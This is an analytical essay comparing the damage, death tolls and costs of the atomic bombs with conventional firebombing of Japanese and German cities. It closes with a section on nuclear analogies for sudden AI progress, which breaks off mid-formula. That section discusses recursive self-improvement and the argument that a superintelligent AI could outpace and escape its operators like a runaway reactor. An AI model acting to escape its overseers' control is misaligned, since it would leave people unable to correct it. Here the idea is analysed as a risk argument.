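Estimates of deaths from the atomic bombings differ by a factor of about two, as Wellerstein notes in *How many people died at Hiroshima and Nagasaki?* (2020). An extract from his longer study on the history site Bunk describes two clusters. The low estimates, from the 1940s, are around 70,000 for Hiroshima and 40,000 for Nagasaki. The high estimates, from a 1977 recount, are around 140,000 and 70,000. The death toll is uncertain partly because nobody knew how many people were in either city, since many had already left or been evacuated.

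Tokyo's police counted 83,793 dead and its fire department estimated 97,000, according to A Medley of Potpourri's *Bombing of Tokyo* (2019). The blog quotes the historian Mark Selden, who thinks even 100,000 is arguably too low, given the crowding, the wind and survivors' accounts.

Estimates of the deaths in German cities have fallen over time. The National Security Resources Board reported at least 60,000 deaths in Hamburg, but most later estimates are between 35,000 and 45,000. The Board also reported that Dresden had received a heavier bomb load than Hamburg and passed on claims that more people had died there, but neither seems to be true. In 2010 a commission of historians appointed by the city of Dresden put the toll there at no more than 25,000.

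The atomic bombs were far deadlier than the Tokyo fire for residents of the area destroyed. The Survey gives population densities of 35,000 per square mile for Hiroshima, 65,000 for Nagasaki and 130,000 for the part of Tokyo that burned. Even using the Survey's low death tolls, the atomic bombs killed the equivalent of about 43% of the destroyed area's residents in Hiroshima and 31% in Nagasaki, compared with about 4% in Tokyo.

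Wellerstein (2014), in *Tokyo vs. Hiroshima*, estimates the effects of dropping Little Boy on Tokyo instead of Hiroshima. He combined a 1940 map of Tokyo's population with the death rates at different distances from the Hiroshima explosion. A bomb over the center of the area that burned in March would have killed 213,000 to 344,000 people. One kilometer away, over a more crowded district, it would have killed 267,000 to 381,000. The bomb would have destroyed about a third as much of the city as the firebombing, but killed two to four times as many people.

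One of his readers objected that the comparison is uneven because people in Tokyo knew what to do in an air raid, while people in Hiroshima did not know what was coming. People in Hiroshima were also lightly dressed for August, which left more skin exposed to the flash. Both points are fair, and they suggest that a second or third atomic bomb might have killed fewer people than the first, though it would not necessarily have destroyed fewer buildings.

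### One explosion against many fires

The purpose of a fire raid is to start more fires than the defenders can put out. In Hamburg, two out of three buildings in an area of 4.5 square miles were burning within 20 minutes of the first wave of bombers. About half of the bomb load in raids on Germany was high explosive, which blew off roof tiles and windows, broke water mains and kept firefighters in their shelters. High explosive made up less than 1% of the load dropped on Japanese cities, which burned more easily.

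Many separate fires could merge into a firestorm if there was little wind. The hot gas over Hamburg rose in a column about 2.5 miles high, drawing in air from all sides. A mile and a half from the fire, this raised the wind from 11 to 33 miles per hour, and at the fire's edge the wind uprooted trees three feet thick. The inward wind also kept the fire from spreading much farther.

In a strong wind, the column leaned over and the fire moved across the city as a wall of flame, which the National Security Resources Board calls a conflagration. This happened in Tokyo, where the bombers aimed at about 8 square miles but a 28-mile-per-hour wind carried the fire across more than 15 in six hours. People died from burns, lack of oxygen, carbon monoxide, falling debris and the crush of the crowds, and it was often hard to tell which had killed them, according to a passage quoted in *American Fire Bombing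 and Atomic Bombing of Japan in History and Memory*.

An atomic bomb does its damage from a single point. Heat and nuclear radiation arrive first, and at greater distances the blast follows seconds later. In Hiroshima, the flash seriously burned people in the open within about 4,500 feet of the point below the explosion, and the radiation was lethal out to an average of about 3,000 feet. The blast crushed typical wooden houses out to about 7,300 feet.

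Both atomic bombs exploded high in the air, so their blast pressure was not especially great anywhere. A 100-pound bomb exploding on the ground produces a higher pressure over the nearest 1,000 square feet than either atomic bomb did anywhere in its city. But an ordinary bomb's blast ends so quickly that it tends to punch holes in walls, while the atomic blasts lasted about a second and pushed whole buildings over.

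Fire then did much of the remaining damage in Hiroshima. Most of the fires began when collapsing houses fell onto charcoal stoves or damaged electrical wiring, and they merged into a firestorm that covered 4.4 square miles. The bomb had killed or critically injured 80% of the firefighters on duty and destroyed 68% of the fire trucks. The area destroyed therefore depended on both the energy the bomb released and how easily the city burned.

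### Wind, walls, warnings and hills

The same bomb load could have very different effects in different cities, partly because of how the buildings were constructed. The older houses in German cities had brick walls between them, and in an ordinary fire a wall that rose above the roofs had about a 90% chance of stopping the flames. Japanese houses were mostly wood, bamboo and straw matting, with no such walls. The damage also depended on how crowded the buildings were. In one study of Japanese cities, fire damaged 16% of the areas where buildings covered 5 to 20% of the ground, but 82% of those where they covered 40 to 50%.

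Strong buildings also reduced the damage from the atomic bombs. Little Boy severely damaged wooden houses over 6 square miles, but reinforced concrete buildings over only 0.05 square miles. The area a bomb destroys therefore depends heavily on the types of buildings there.

Fat Man was more powerful than Little Boy but destroyed less than half as much of its target, because it exploded over a narrow valley whose hills protected much of Nagasaki. The Survey estimates that the damaged area would have been about five times as large on flat, fully built-up ground. The terrain and the lower density of buildings probably also explain why no firestorm developed there.

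Warning greatly reduced the number of deaths. A raid on Yokohama, a city of 900,000, destroyed 47% of it in less than an hour but killed fewer than 5,000 people. By then many cities had cleared strips of houses to make firebreaks. These often failed to stop fires because bombs fell on both sides, but they gave people a way out. American aircraft also dropped leaflets naming cities that might be bombed next.

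In Hiroshima the all-clear had sounded before the bomb fell, because the authorities had seen only a few planes. In Nagasaki the alarm was badly handled, and only about 400 people were in the city's tunnel shelters. Everyone away from the entrances survived, even those almost directly under the explosion. The tunnels could hold roughly 100,000 people, so a proper alarm could have saved a large share of those who died.

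### Why damage grows more slowly than energy

If the energy of an explosion, E, spread evenly through a sphere of air with radius r, the energy in each cubic meter would be proportional to E/r³, because the sphere's volume is (4/3)πr³. Energy per cubic meter has the same units as pressure, and the blast pressure at a given distance depends on this ratio. A real blast concentrates its energy near the front of the wave, but blasts of different sizes have the same shape, so E/r³ still determines the pressure.

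If houses of a certain type collapse at a certain pressure, an explosion of energy E will destroy them out to the distance r where E/r³ has fallen to a fixed value. The radius of destruction therefore grows as E^(1/3), which is the cube-root rule for blast, and the area destroyed, πr², grows as E^(2/3).

Little Boy's 7,300-foot radius for the collapse of wooden houses gives an area of 6 square miles. The table applies the law to bombs with 8 and 1,000 times its yield, assuming that they explode at proportionally greater heights:

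| Yield compared with Little Boy | Yield | Radius (miles) | Area (square miles) | Square miles per kiloton |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 kilotons | 1.4 | 6 | 0.40 |
| 8 | 120 kilotons | 2.8 | 24 | 0.20 |
| 1,000 | 15 megatons | 14 | 600 | 0.04 |

Eight Little Boys, spaced so that the areas they destroyed did not overlap, would flatten 48 square miles, twice as much as one bomb with the same total yield. A thousand would flatten 6,000 square miles, ten times as much as one 15-megaton bomb. A very large bomb wastes most of its energy on the air above it and on flattening the center much more thoroughly than necessary.

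The law applies only to blast. In clear air, heat weakens with distance mainly because it spreads over a sphere, whose area grows with the square of its radius. The distance at which heat can burn something therefore grows with the square root of the energy, and the burned area grows in proportion to the energy. Haze reduces this growth, and large bombs give off their heat more slowly, which makes it less effective. Even so, fire tends to cause a larger share of the damage as yields increase.

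Blast from small bombs does not fit the law well either. The Survey's chapter gives the distance at which various bombs damage the structure of brick buildings. For Fat Man it averaged 6,000 feet. The last column compares the area damaged per kilogram of bomb:

| Conventional bomb | Radius of damage (feet) | Fat Man's advantage per kilogram |
|---|---|---|
| 500 pounds | 55 | 570 times |
| 1,000 pounds | 80 | 540 times |
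| 1 ton | 110 | 570 times |
| 2 tons | 200 | 350 times |
| 10 tons (hypothetical) | 400 | 430 times |

If the cube-root law held from a one-ton bomb to Fat Man's 20,000 tons, the damage radius would grow about 27-fold, from 110 feet to roughly 3,000. The actual radius was twice that, so Fat Man damaged as much area as about 3,000 one-ton bombs, instead of the roughly 740 the law predicts. This is likely because its blast lasted longer. A brick wall may survive a very brief blow but not the same pressure for a full second. The law works better between bombs that are already large, because their blasts last long enough that the damage depends mostly on pressure.

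Still, Fat Man's advantage in damage was only about a tenth of its advantage in energy, which was 4,300-fold per kilogram.

### How many bombers one bomb replaced

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey estimated that an ordinary raid would have needed 220 B-29s to match the damage and casualties in Hiroshima. They would have carried 2,100 tons of bombs, made up of 1,200 tons of incendiaries, 400 tons of high explosive and 500 tons of fragmentation bombs, which are designed to kill people. The chapter on the atomic bomb gives the same tonnage but assumes 10 tons per aircraft, which works out to 210 aircraft. For Nagasaki, the two documents give 125 and 120 aircraft, respectively.

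American bomb tonnages are in short tons of 2,000 pounds, so the equivalent raid's 2,100 tons of bombs weighed about 1.9 million kilograms, or 430 times as much as Little Boy. Little Boy was therefore about 430 times as destructive per kilogram as the raid, although it released 3,400 times as much energy per kilogram as TNT. Its advantage per aircraft was smaller, about 220 times, because it weighed only about half as much as a full load of ordinary bombs.

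Real raids provide a check on the estimate. In the table, each raid's tonnage per square mile gives the weight of bombs that would have destroyed Hiroshima's 4.7 square miles at that rate. The April figures come from *Perdition*, an article about a less famous raid on Tokyo.

| Basis for comparison | Tons per square mile | Tons to match Hiroshima | Little Boy's advantage per kilogram |
|---|---|---|---|
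| Tokyo, 9–10 March 1945 | 106 | 500 | 100 times |
| Tokyo, 13–14 April 1945 | 186 | 870 | 180 times |
| Survey's estimate, without fragmentation bombs | 340 | 1,600 | 330 times |
| Survey's full estimate | 447 | 2,100 | 430 times |
| Average of 93 raids on Japanese cities | 627 | 2,900 | 610 times |

The Survey's estimate is a reasonable middle figure for physical damage. The March raid was unusually efficient because of wind and crowded wooden buildings. Many later raids hit smaller towns, where a bomb was more likely to land on open ground or on something already burning.

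The estimate is much less convincing for deaths. The April raid on Tokyo involved 327 bombers and 2,120 tons of bombs, almost exactly the tonnage in the Survey's estimate. It burned 11.4 square miles, more than twice the area destroyed in Hiroshima, but killed 2,459 people. It is hard to believe that replacing 500 tons of those bombs with fragmentation bombs would have raised the number of deaths to 70,000, especially if people had time to take shelter.

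Little Boy's advantage in deaths per ton depends even more on which raid it is compared with. The March raid killed about 50 people per ton of bombs, and the average raid killed fewer than two. Little Boy killed about 14,400 people per ton of its own weight, based on the Survey's lower figure of 70,000 deaths. That is about 290 times the rate of the March raid and 8,800 times the rate of the average raid. The ratio to the average raid is higher than the bomb's advantage in energy, mainly because Hiroshima had no effective warning.

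Conventional bombing had also just become much more destructive without any new explosive. Before March 1945, B-29s had mostly bombed Japanese aircraft factories from about 30,000 feet, and fewer than 10% of their bombs hit the target area. They then switched to dropping incendiaries on cities at night from about 7,000 feet. In ten days they burned 31 square miles of four cities and lost 22 aircraft. The record for area destroyed in a single raid rose sharply in March and was not broken in August, when the atomic bombs were dropped.

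### Wilson's comparison

Ward Wilson, an independent scholar, argues that Hiroshima was not very different from the other raids of the summer of 1945. In *The Winning Weapon?* (2007), he points out that American bombers attacked 25 Japanese cities in the three weeks before Hiroshima, and that eight of them suffered greater damage. None had as many casualties as Hiroshima. Over the summer, Japan had lost a city to bombing about every other day. The blog Isegoria quotes his description of the reports Japan's leaders received on 17 July, after four cities had burned overnight. Kuwana was more than 75% destroyed and Numazu about 90%. By comparison, Hiroshima lost roughly two-thirds of its densely built-up center.

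These percentages somewhat favor Wilson's argument, because it is easier to destroy most of a small town than most of a large city, and by then the bombers were attacking places with as few as 30,000 people. In Carnegie Council's *Five Myths About Nuclear Weapons* (2013), Wilson instead ranks 68 bombed cities by deaths and puts Hiroshima second, after Tokyo. That ranking depends on the low estimate of deaths in Hiroshima, which would probably rank first on the high estimate of 140,000.

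Wilson also compares the explosive power of the raids. He assumes that a typical raid involved 500 bombers carrying 8,000 to 10,000 pounds each, and puts the total at 4 to 5 kilotons. Those loads add up to 2 to 2.5 kilotons, so his figure of 16 kilotons for Hiroshima is six to eight times as much, not three to four. Five hundred bombers is also far too many for a typical raid. The Survey's average was 173 aircraft and 1,129 tons, and Hiroshima's yield was about 14 times that tonnage.

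The mistake weakens his case less than it might seem to, because he correctly adds that a single large explosion wastes much of its force at the center. The Survey's figure of 2,100 tons allows for this waste. By that measure, Hiroshima was equal to slightly less than two average raids by weight of bombs, which was severe but well within what the B-29s could already do.

His larger argument is that the atomic bomb did not cause Japan to surrender. He notes that Japan's Supreme Council did not meet for two days after the attack on Hiroshima was confirmed, but met within about six hours of learning that the Soviet Union had invaded Manchuria. The Survey gives the bomb some credit because the prime minister used fear of further atomic attacks to bring the emperor into the debate. But it also concluded that Japan would have surrendered by the end of 1945 even without the bomb, the Soviet attack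 or an invasion. The dispute is about how leaders responded to the destruction of cities, and their response is a poor measure of how much destruction a weapon can cause.

A better reply to Wilson is that one aircraft had done as much damage as more than 200 would have done with ordinary bombs. The Survey calculated that an atomic bomb made a single bomber 50 to 250 times as destructive, depending on the target. The B-29s already in the Pacific had spent five months attacking 66 cities with ordinary bombs and had destroyed about 40% of the cities' built-up area. The same aircraft could have destroyed every Japanese city of more than 30,000 people in one day if they had carried enough atomic bombs.

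A commenter on *The abruptness of nuclear weapons* similarly suggests that the right measure is the time needed to destroy each target. In his view, the conventional bombing that matched the atomic bombs took whole campaigns, while each atomic bombing was a single mission. This overstates the difference, since the March raid on Tokyo was also a single mission. Atomic bombs have the advantage when an air force wants to destroy many cities at once, because a fleet of several hundred bombers with conventional bombs can attack only a few cities a night.

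Relying on one aircraft also has a disadvantage, because the attack fails if fighters shoot that aircraft down. A conventional fleet can lose a tenth of its planes and still burn the city. Another commenter on the same post doubts that the slow planes carrying early atomic bombs could have reached a well-defended target. The Survey acknowledged that atomic bombing depended on control of the air, but thought it rash to expect any defense to stop every plane, and a single plane that got through could now destroy a city.

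Wilson's comparison is strongest for the summer of 1945, when atomic bombs were scarce. In July, American bombers dropped 42,700 tons on Japan, which by the Survey's estimate could have done about 20 times the damage done at Hiroshima. The Americans planned to reach 115,000 tons a month, enough for about 55 times the damage. They expected to have ten atomic bombs ready by the end of November, so ordinary bombs would still have been the main means of destroying Japanese cities for the rest of that year.

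Firebombing and nuclear attack quickly became less comparable as production of nuclear weapons grew. The National Interest's *Hiroshima, Nagasaki and the New Logic of Nuclear Deterrence* argues that Wilson's conclusions fail for later arsenals because nuclear weapons became far more powerful and far more numerous. It describes hydrogen bombs as at least ten times as destructive as Little Boy. By the two-thirds law, flattening ten times the area takes about 32 times the yield, or roughly 480 kilotons, which many hydrogen bombs exceeded.

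In 1950, before it had the hydrogen bomb, the United States had 299 atomic bombs. If each could do as much damage as Little Boy, together they could do as much damage as about 630,000 tons of ordinary bombs, nearly as much as the 656,400 tons that Allied aircraft dropped in the entire Pacific war.

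## Explosive power per dollar

The first atomic bombs released thousands of times as much energy per kilogram as TNT, but probably no more energy per dollar. Nuclear weapons became far cheaper than TNT for the same energy only in the following decade. AI Impacts' estimates give a rough comparison, with two prices for the first bombs depending on whether the cost of the whole programme is included:

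| Date of price | Explosive | 2014 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1920 | Ammonium nitrate | 5,600 |
| 1920 | TNT | 10,400 |
| 1946 | Fat Man-type bomb, marginal cost | 16,800 |
| 1946 | Fat Man-type bomb, average cost | 111,000 |
| 2013 | Planned American arsenal | 400 |

AI Impacts bases its TNT estimate on a price of 44 cents a pound, which it converts to $5.20 in 2014 money and multiplies by 2,000 to get the price per ton. Ammonium nitrate has only 0.42 times the strength of TNT, so AI Impacts divides its price by 0.42. The original source gave a range of 10 to 15.5 cents a pound for ammonium nitrate, and AI Impacts used the lowest price. The highest would give about $8,700 per ton of TNT equivalent.

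AI Impacts calculates the marginal cost per ton of an atomic bomb's explosive power by dividing $25 million, or $335 million in 2014 money, by 20,000 tons of TNT. It calculates the average cost by dividing $20 billion by the 180,000 tons that nine such bombs would yield. It also cites a programme cost of $26 billion, which fits inflation better and would raise the average to $144,000 per ton.

The modern figure comes from a plan to spend $60 billion on 3,000 weapons. AI Impacts assumes that each would yield 50 kilotons, the maximum for the B61-12 bomb, for a total of 150 million tons. The figure is a poor guide to how cheap nuclear explosive power can be, because the B61-12 was not designed to get the highest yield for the money and some of the 3,000 weapons were refurbished old ones. One of the bombs the B61-12 replaces yields up to 360 kilotons, which would come to $56 a ton at the same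 $20 million per weapon.

### Checking the wartime prices

AI Impacts dates its TNT price to 1920, but the source is a 1918 congressional hearing, and consumer prices rose by about a third between those years. The price also needs to be converted from a 2,000-pound ton to the metric ton used for TNT equivalent, which is about 10% heavier. Correcting both raises the price of TNT to about $15,200 per metric ton in 2014 dollars, which nearly closes the gap with the atomic bomb's marginal cost.

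The price of TNT in 1918 is weak evidence of its price in 1945. During the First World War, TNT makers depended on coke ovens for their main raw material, toluene, which was scarce. Oil refineries supplied large amounts of toluene during the Second World War, so TNT was probably cheaper. At 10 cents a pound, for example, TNT would have cost about $220 a metric ton in 1945. The energy of a $25 million atomic bomb cost $1,250 per ton of TNT equivalent, nearly six times as much.

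The $25 million figure comes from a conversation just before the Nagasaki mission took off. Admiral William Purnell asked the pilot, Charles Sweeney, whether he knew what the bomb cost. Sweeney answered, "About $25 million", and Purnell told him to make sure they got their money's worth. As a pilot, Sweeney had no particular reason to know the cost of producing one more bomb, and he may not have meant that cost.

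Production in 1946 suggests he was not far off. The American stockpile grew from two bombs to nine that year, and tests in the Pacific used two more, so the programme made about nine. It spent roughly $300 million that year, or about $34 million per bomb. Some of that money paid for research and construction, so producing one more bomb probably cost less.

A fairer comparison would use the price of complete conventional bombs, since a bare block of TNT has no casing or fuse. The Brookings figures on wartime spending imply that the United States spent about $3 billion on conventional bombs, mines and grenades. Its aircraft dropped about 2 million short tons of bombs, so filled bombs cannot have cost much more than $1,650 per metric ton on average. If about half of that weight was explosive, the price was at most $3,300 per metric ton of explosive. The real price was probably well below this,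 because the $3 billion also bought mines, grenades and unused bombs.

| Explosive | 1945 dollars per ton of TNT equivalent |
|---|---|
| TNT at its 1918 price, adjusted for inflation | 1,150 |
| Filled conventional bombs | 3,300 at most |
| Atomic bomb at Sweeney's price | 1,250 |
| Atomic bomb, from spending in 1946 | 1,700 |
| Atomic bomb, average of the 14 made by the end of 1946 | 7,900 |

These figures are too rough to show whether atomic or conventional explosive power was cheaper in 1945. At the margin, an atomic bomb could have cost several times as much as TNT for the same explosive power, or a half to a third as much as filled conventional bombs. But the figures do rule out a gain per dollar anywhere near as large as the jump in energy per kilogram. To match that jump, a 20-kiloton bomb would have had to cost less than $10,000.

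### Adding the cost of delivery

Explosives were a small part of the cost of bombing a city. In December 1945, Oppenheimer told a Senate committee that he had seen a figure of $10 for each pound of explosive delivered to the enemy. He did not know whether the figure was reliable but called it "surely not a crazy one", and he believed Army Ordnance used it (transcript published by the bookseller Ptak, 2019). That is $20,000 a short ton, more than ten times the highest plausible price of the conventional bomb itself.

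The Strategic Bombing Survey equated the Hiroshima attack with 2,100 tons of ordinary bombs, which would therefore have cost $42 million to deliver. The next table compares what the two attacks needed, assuming 11 men and 6,000 gallons of fuel for each B-29. Aircraft losses are based on the fire raids of March 1945, in which 22 aircraft were lost and 31 square miles burned.

| | Hiroshima mission | Equivalent conventional raid |
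|---|---|---|
| B-29s | 7, including weather planes and a spare | 210–220 |
| Airmen | about 80 | about 2,400 |
| Fuel (gallons) | about 40,000 | about 1.3 million |
| Bombers lost | 0 | 3 or 4 |

A B-29 cost a little over $600,000, so the lost aircraft would have accounted for only about 5% of the $42 million. Most of the rest presumably went to building and supplying island bases, training crews, maintaining aircraft, and replacing worn-out ones.

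At $10 a pound, delivering Little Boy would have cost only $97,000. That is surely too low, because the Air Force kept a special unit of about 1,800 people to drop atomic bombs, and it carried out only two such attacks. But even ten times as much would have been small beside the price of the bomb. Whether the atomic attack was cheaper than the conventional raid therefore depends almost entirely on how one prices the bomb:

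| Price of the bomb | Basis | Cost of the attack (equivalent raid = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| $945 million | All spending to the end of 1945, divided by the two bombs dropped | 22 |
| $157 million | All spending to the end of 1946, divided by 14 bombs | 3.7 |
| $25 million | Sweeney's figure | 0.6 |
| $1 million | A price for large-scale production | 0.03 |

The atomic bomb compares better with conventional bombs on cost when delivery is counted as well as explosive energy. In 1945, destroying a city with one more atomic bomb was probably slightly cheaper than with another large conventional raid, excluding the cost of building the factories that made the bomb.

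The physicist Patrick Blackett was among the best-known sceptics about the bomb's military value. According to *Russia and the Bomb* (1948), The Spectator's review of his book on atomic energy, Blackett thought atomic bombs were not an altogether different order of weapon. He assumed that about 400 improved atomic bombs would do as much material damage as the 1.3 million tons of ordinary bombs dropped on Germany. That makes each atomic bomb equivalent to about 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs, more than the Survey's figure for Hiroshima.

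At Oppenheimer's $20,000 a ton, delivering 3,250 tons of ordinary bombs would cost $65 million. An atomic bomb at $25 million would still cost less than half as much. But Blackett was arguing about how many atomic bombs it would take to win a war, so he could accept that they were cheap without accepting that a few would be decisive.

### Cost per death

In *The abruptness of nuclear weapons*, Christiano compares the cost per death of atomic bombing and firebombing. He takes a figure of £5,000 per death for firebombing from a thesis, tentatively converts it to $10,000, and assumes that each atomic bomb killed about 100,000 people. At that rate, killing as many people as one atomic bomb did would have cost $1 billion by firebombing. The United States dropped two atomic bombs, and its whole programme cost about $2 billion, so he concludes that the bombs were competitive even with development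 costs included.

Both of his inputs are uncertain. A pound was worth about $4 during the war, so if the thesis used wartime pounds, £5,000 was about $20,000 and the atomic bombs were twice as cost-effective. But 100,000 deaths per bomb is near the top of the range, since estimates for Hiroshima and Nagasaki together imply an average of roughly 55,000 to 105,000.

The cost per death from firebombing also varied widely. At $10 per pound of bombs dropped, the March 1945 raid on Tokyo cost about $400 for each person it killed, while the average raid on a Japanese city cost more than $10,000. If the Hiroshima bomb cost $25 million, that attack cost roughly $180 to $360 per death. With development costs included, the two atomic attacks cost about $9,000 to $17,000 per death, which is similar to the average firebombing raid but far more than the Tokyo raid.

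Christiano's claim that atomic bombs were about ten times cheaper by 1950 also compares them with firebombing. He thinks their cost per unit of energy stayed close to that of conventional explosives for several years after the war. By his reckoning, the United States had more than 100 bombs by 1950, so the original $2 billion came to less than $20 million per bomb, about equal to the manufacturing cost. A total of $45 million is about a twentieth of the $1 billion he allows for killing 100,000 people with conventional bombs. "Ten times cheaper" is therefore cautious by his own figures, though a later attack on a city that expected it might have killed fewer people.

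### The promise of cheap bombs

In 1941 the MAUD Committee wrote that uranium was "considerably cheaper" than ordinary explosives, both for the energy released and for the damage done. It estimated that a £5 million plant could supply three bombs a month, each as destructive as 1,800 tons of TNT. A year's bombs would equal 64,800 tons. Dividing the plant's entire cost by that one year's output gives £77 a ton, or about $310, excluding running costs.

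The real plants cost more than 40 times as much, which would raise the first year's figure to over $12,000 a ton, about ten times the price of TNT in the table of wartime prices. The committee was wrong about the first bombs, but its reasoning applied better to later ones, because a country that has paid for a plant can keep using it for years.

Oppenheimer made the same point in November 1945. He said that in a serious effort to build an atomic arsenal, using only methods already in use, each bomb would cost about a thousandth of $1 billion, the figure people might get by dividing the project's $2 billion cost by the two bombs dropped (Oppenheimer 1946, *Atomic Weapons*). This implies about $1 million per bomb, little more than the price of one and a half B-29s, or $50 per ton of TNT equivalent.

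A month later he gave the Senate committee a more detailed comparison. Delivering 10,000 tons of ordinary explosive at $10 a pound would cost $200 million. He put the atomic bomb's cost advantage at more than 100 times for the same tonnage, and between 10 and 100 times for the same area destroyed. The second figure was lower because one large explosion wastes energy at its center. Secrecy prevented him from giving the bomb's cost, but an advantage of more than 100 times implies less than $2 million. At $25 million a bomb, the advantage would have been only about eightfold.

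Two others reached similar conclusions at about the same time. The physicist William Shockley, later a co-inventor of the transistor, wrote a five-page paper in late 1945. According to Ptak (2008), Shockley estimated that destroying a square mile with atomic bombs would cost a hundredth as much as with conventional ones. General Henry Arnold, who had led the Army Air Forces, contributed to the 1946 book *One World or None*. According to Time's *Science* column, he thought that B-29s carrying $200 million worth of atomic bombs could have done in one day all the damage that B-29s did to Japan.

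Arnold's total also requires very cheap bombs. The B-29s attacked 66 Japanese cities with ordinary bombs. At one atomic bomb per city, $200 million would allow about $3 million per bomb, but would have bought eight bombs at Sweeney's price.

These estimates describe what bombs could cost under mass production, not what the United States was paying in 1945 and 1946. The $1 million price also leaves out the cost of the existing factories. Spreading $2 billion over 100 bombs adds $20 million to the cost of each, and it would take 2,000 bombs to bring that added cost down to $1 million.

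### The fall in price

The price per ton fell partly because the cost of the factories was spread over more bombs, and partly because each bomb released more energy. The Mk-4 of 1949 yielded up to 31 kilotons. If it cost the same $25 million as Fat Man, its energy cost about $800 a ton at that yield, a third less than Fat Man's.

Hydrogen bombs increased explosive power per dollar much more. The Mk-15 of 1955 had 190 times the yield of Fat Man. Even if it cost ten times as much to make as Fat Man, after adjusting for inflation, its energy cost about $66 a ton in 1945 dollars. That is about a twentieth of Fat Man's marginal cost per ton and well below any likely price for TNT. The Mk-15 would have had to cost nearly $5 billion to match Fat Man's marginal cost per ton.

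The sharpest single drop in the price of explosive energy may have come with fusion. The EC-17 of 1954 had 22 times the yield of the Mk-18, the largest fission bomb. Even if it cost five times as much, the price per unit of energy fell by more than three-quarters. The EC-17 may have cost less than that, because lithium deuteride and ordinary uranium were probably much cheaper than the highly enriched uranium that a large fission bomb needed. Without reliable prices for individual bombs, this is only a plausible guess. If it is right, the biggest jump in energy per dollar came with fusion, whereas the sudden jump in energy per kilogram came with fission.

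*Atomic Audit*, a Brookings history of American nuclear spending, says that by 1950 people considered nuclear weapons a relatively inexpensive way of getting "a bigger bang for a buck", and that the armed forces adopted them widely on that basis. In a passage quoted by AI Impacts, the book says "this assumption was never validated." By the time it was published, the country had spent more than $5 trillion on nuclear weapons over half a century, with little attention to the total.

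AI Impacts is too cautious about explosive energy when it takes this disagreement as weak evidence that nuclear weapons were neither much cheaper nor much more expensive than other weapons. The total yield of the American stockpile peaked at about 20,500 megatons in 1960. Dividing the whole $5 trillion by that yield gives about $250 per ton of TNT equivalent, or less than $400 in 2014 dollars. This figure is much too high because it includes decades of later spending, yet it is less than a twentieth of AI Impacts' price for TNT.

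Nobody verified whether cheap explosive power saved the United States money. Bombers, missiles and submarines accounted for far more of the $5 trillion than the warheads did. The low price per ton also gave the armed forces a reason to buy many more tons than they would have bought as TNT. No country would have paid for 20,500 megatons of conventional explosives, so their price is a poor measure of what the United States saved.

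AI Impacts could not calculate a discontinuity in energy per dollar because it had no long record of the price of explosives. The price of nuclear explosive power later fell quickly. A drop from $1,250 a ton in 1945 to $66 in 1955 would mean that the price halved about every two and a half years. But this progress was spread over a decade, most of it after the first bomb, and it started from an unremarkable price.

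### What the price per ton leaves out

The MAUD Committee thought the bomb would save money, but it gave "overwhelming importance" to the concentrated destruction, the effect on morale and the saving in air effort. An air force might reasonably pay more for the same explosive power if one aircraft could carry it.

The strategist Bernard Brodie thought atomic bombs mainly changed how quickly a war could do its damage. He wrote in *Implications for Military Policy* (1946) that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as effectively, but that atomic bombs would concentrate the violence of a war into a much shorter period. People who had thought it horrible for a war to last four or five years now faced wars that might last a few days. He expected more deaths for the same physical damage, because a few aircraft flying very high would give a city less warning than a large fleet.

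The speed of a bombing campaign can also change the damage it does. In *Letter on Blackett's Book* (*Physics Today*, April 1949), Volta Torrey, a journalist who had helped write part of the Strategic Bombing Survey, criticized Blackett for treating 400 atomic bombs as equivalent to years of raids on Germany. Torrey pointed out that ten plants had made 80% of Germany's aviation gasoline. Allied bombers first attacked such plants in May 1944, and the German air force's fuel consumption fell from 195,000 tons that month to 41,000 in November. Destroying all ten plants promptly might have done more to end the war than dropping a much greater tonnage of bombs over several years.

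Torrey's example depends only partly on atomic bombs, since ordinary bombs did cut the fuel supply, and part of his point was that the Allies chose the right targets late. But a conventional force has to attack a large plant repeatedly as the defenders repair it. An atomic bomb could wreck the plant in one attack, which also makes the timing easier to control.

These objections are strong reasons not to judge the bomb by its price alone. Price still matters, because a country's budget and factories limit how many cities or plants it can attack in a day. In 1945 the factories were the tighter limit, since they could not have produced fifty atomic bombs overnight, whatever the budget.

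Concentrating explosive power in one bomb is also a disadvantage when the target is small. Oppenheimer told the senators that nobody would use an atomic bomb to knock out three houses. Even a free atomic bomb would have been the wrong weapon for that job, though one could be worth buying at several times the price of TNT if the target were a large city.

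## Two nuclear arguments for sudden gains in AI

Nuclear weapons appear in two arguments that AI could improve very suddenly. One is about the chain reaction inside a single reactor or bomb. The other is about the history of explosives, in which nuclear weapons were thousands of times more powerful per kilogram than anything before them. People often merge the two arguments because both involve the same weapon, but evidence from AI can support one without supporting the other.

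### The critical-mass argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known advocate of the critical-mass argument. In Grace's summary, adding fissile material to a pile does little until the pile reaches critical mass, and then the reaction grows much faster than the pile did. AI might likewise contribute little to its own development until it reached a critical level of intelligence. Each improvement would then lead to further improvements, a process called recursive self-improvement.

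The idea is older than Yudkowsky's version. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) quotes the mathematician I. J. Good, who guessed in 1959 that no artificial brain would be very useful until it was "somewhere near to the critical size". He expected only a short transition from having no very good machine to having a great many.

In a 2008 essay on AI and global risk, Yudkowsky used the example of Fermi's Chicago reactor, which had a multiplication factor of 1.0006. At that value, the number of fissions doubles about every 1,200 generations. At 0.9994, a chain that starts with one fission produces about 1,700 on average and then ends. Fermi's team raised the factor past 1 by adding material slowly and steadily, so a gradual change in input produced an abrupt change in outcome. Yudkowsky also warned against judging the speed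 of a finished AI by the speed of AI research, because physicists took years to build the reactor but the reaction inside it ran at the speed of nuclear collisions.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares return to reactors in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. A reactor's chain reaction can outpace its operators and amplifies itself, and only a narrow margin separates useful power from a disaster like Chernobyl. They argue that a superintelligent AI would be at least as hard to control, for the same reasons.

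Even below the critical mass, a pile multiplies a steady supply of neutrons from outside, and the multiplication increases as the pile nears that mass. Fermi's team could therefore count neutrons as the pile grew and predict when it would become critical. If the analogy holds, AI should noticeably speed up its own development well before it can do without human researchers.

Economists have a rough AI counterpart to the multiplication factor. In the model that Shah and colleagues describe, A is the efficiency of AI software and I is the amount of research going into it:

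growth rate of A = θ × I^λ ÷ A^β

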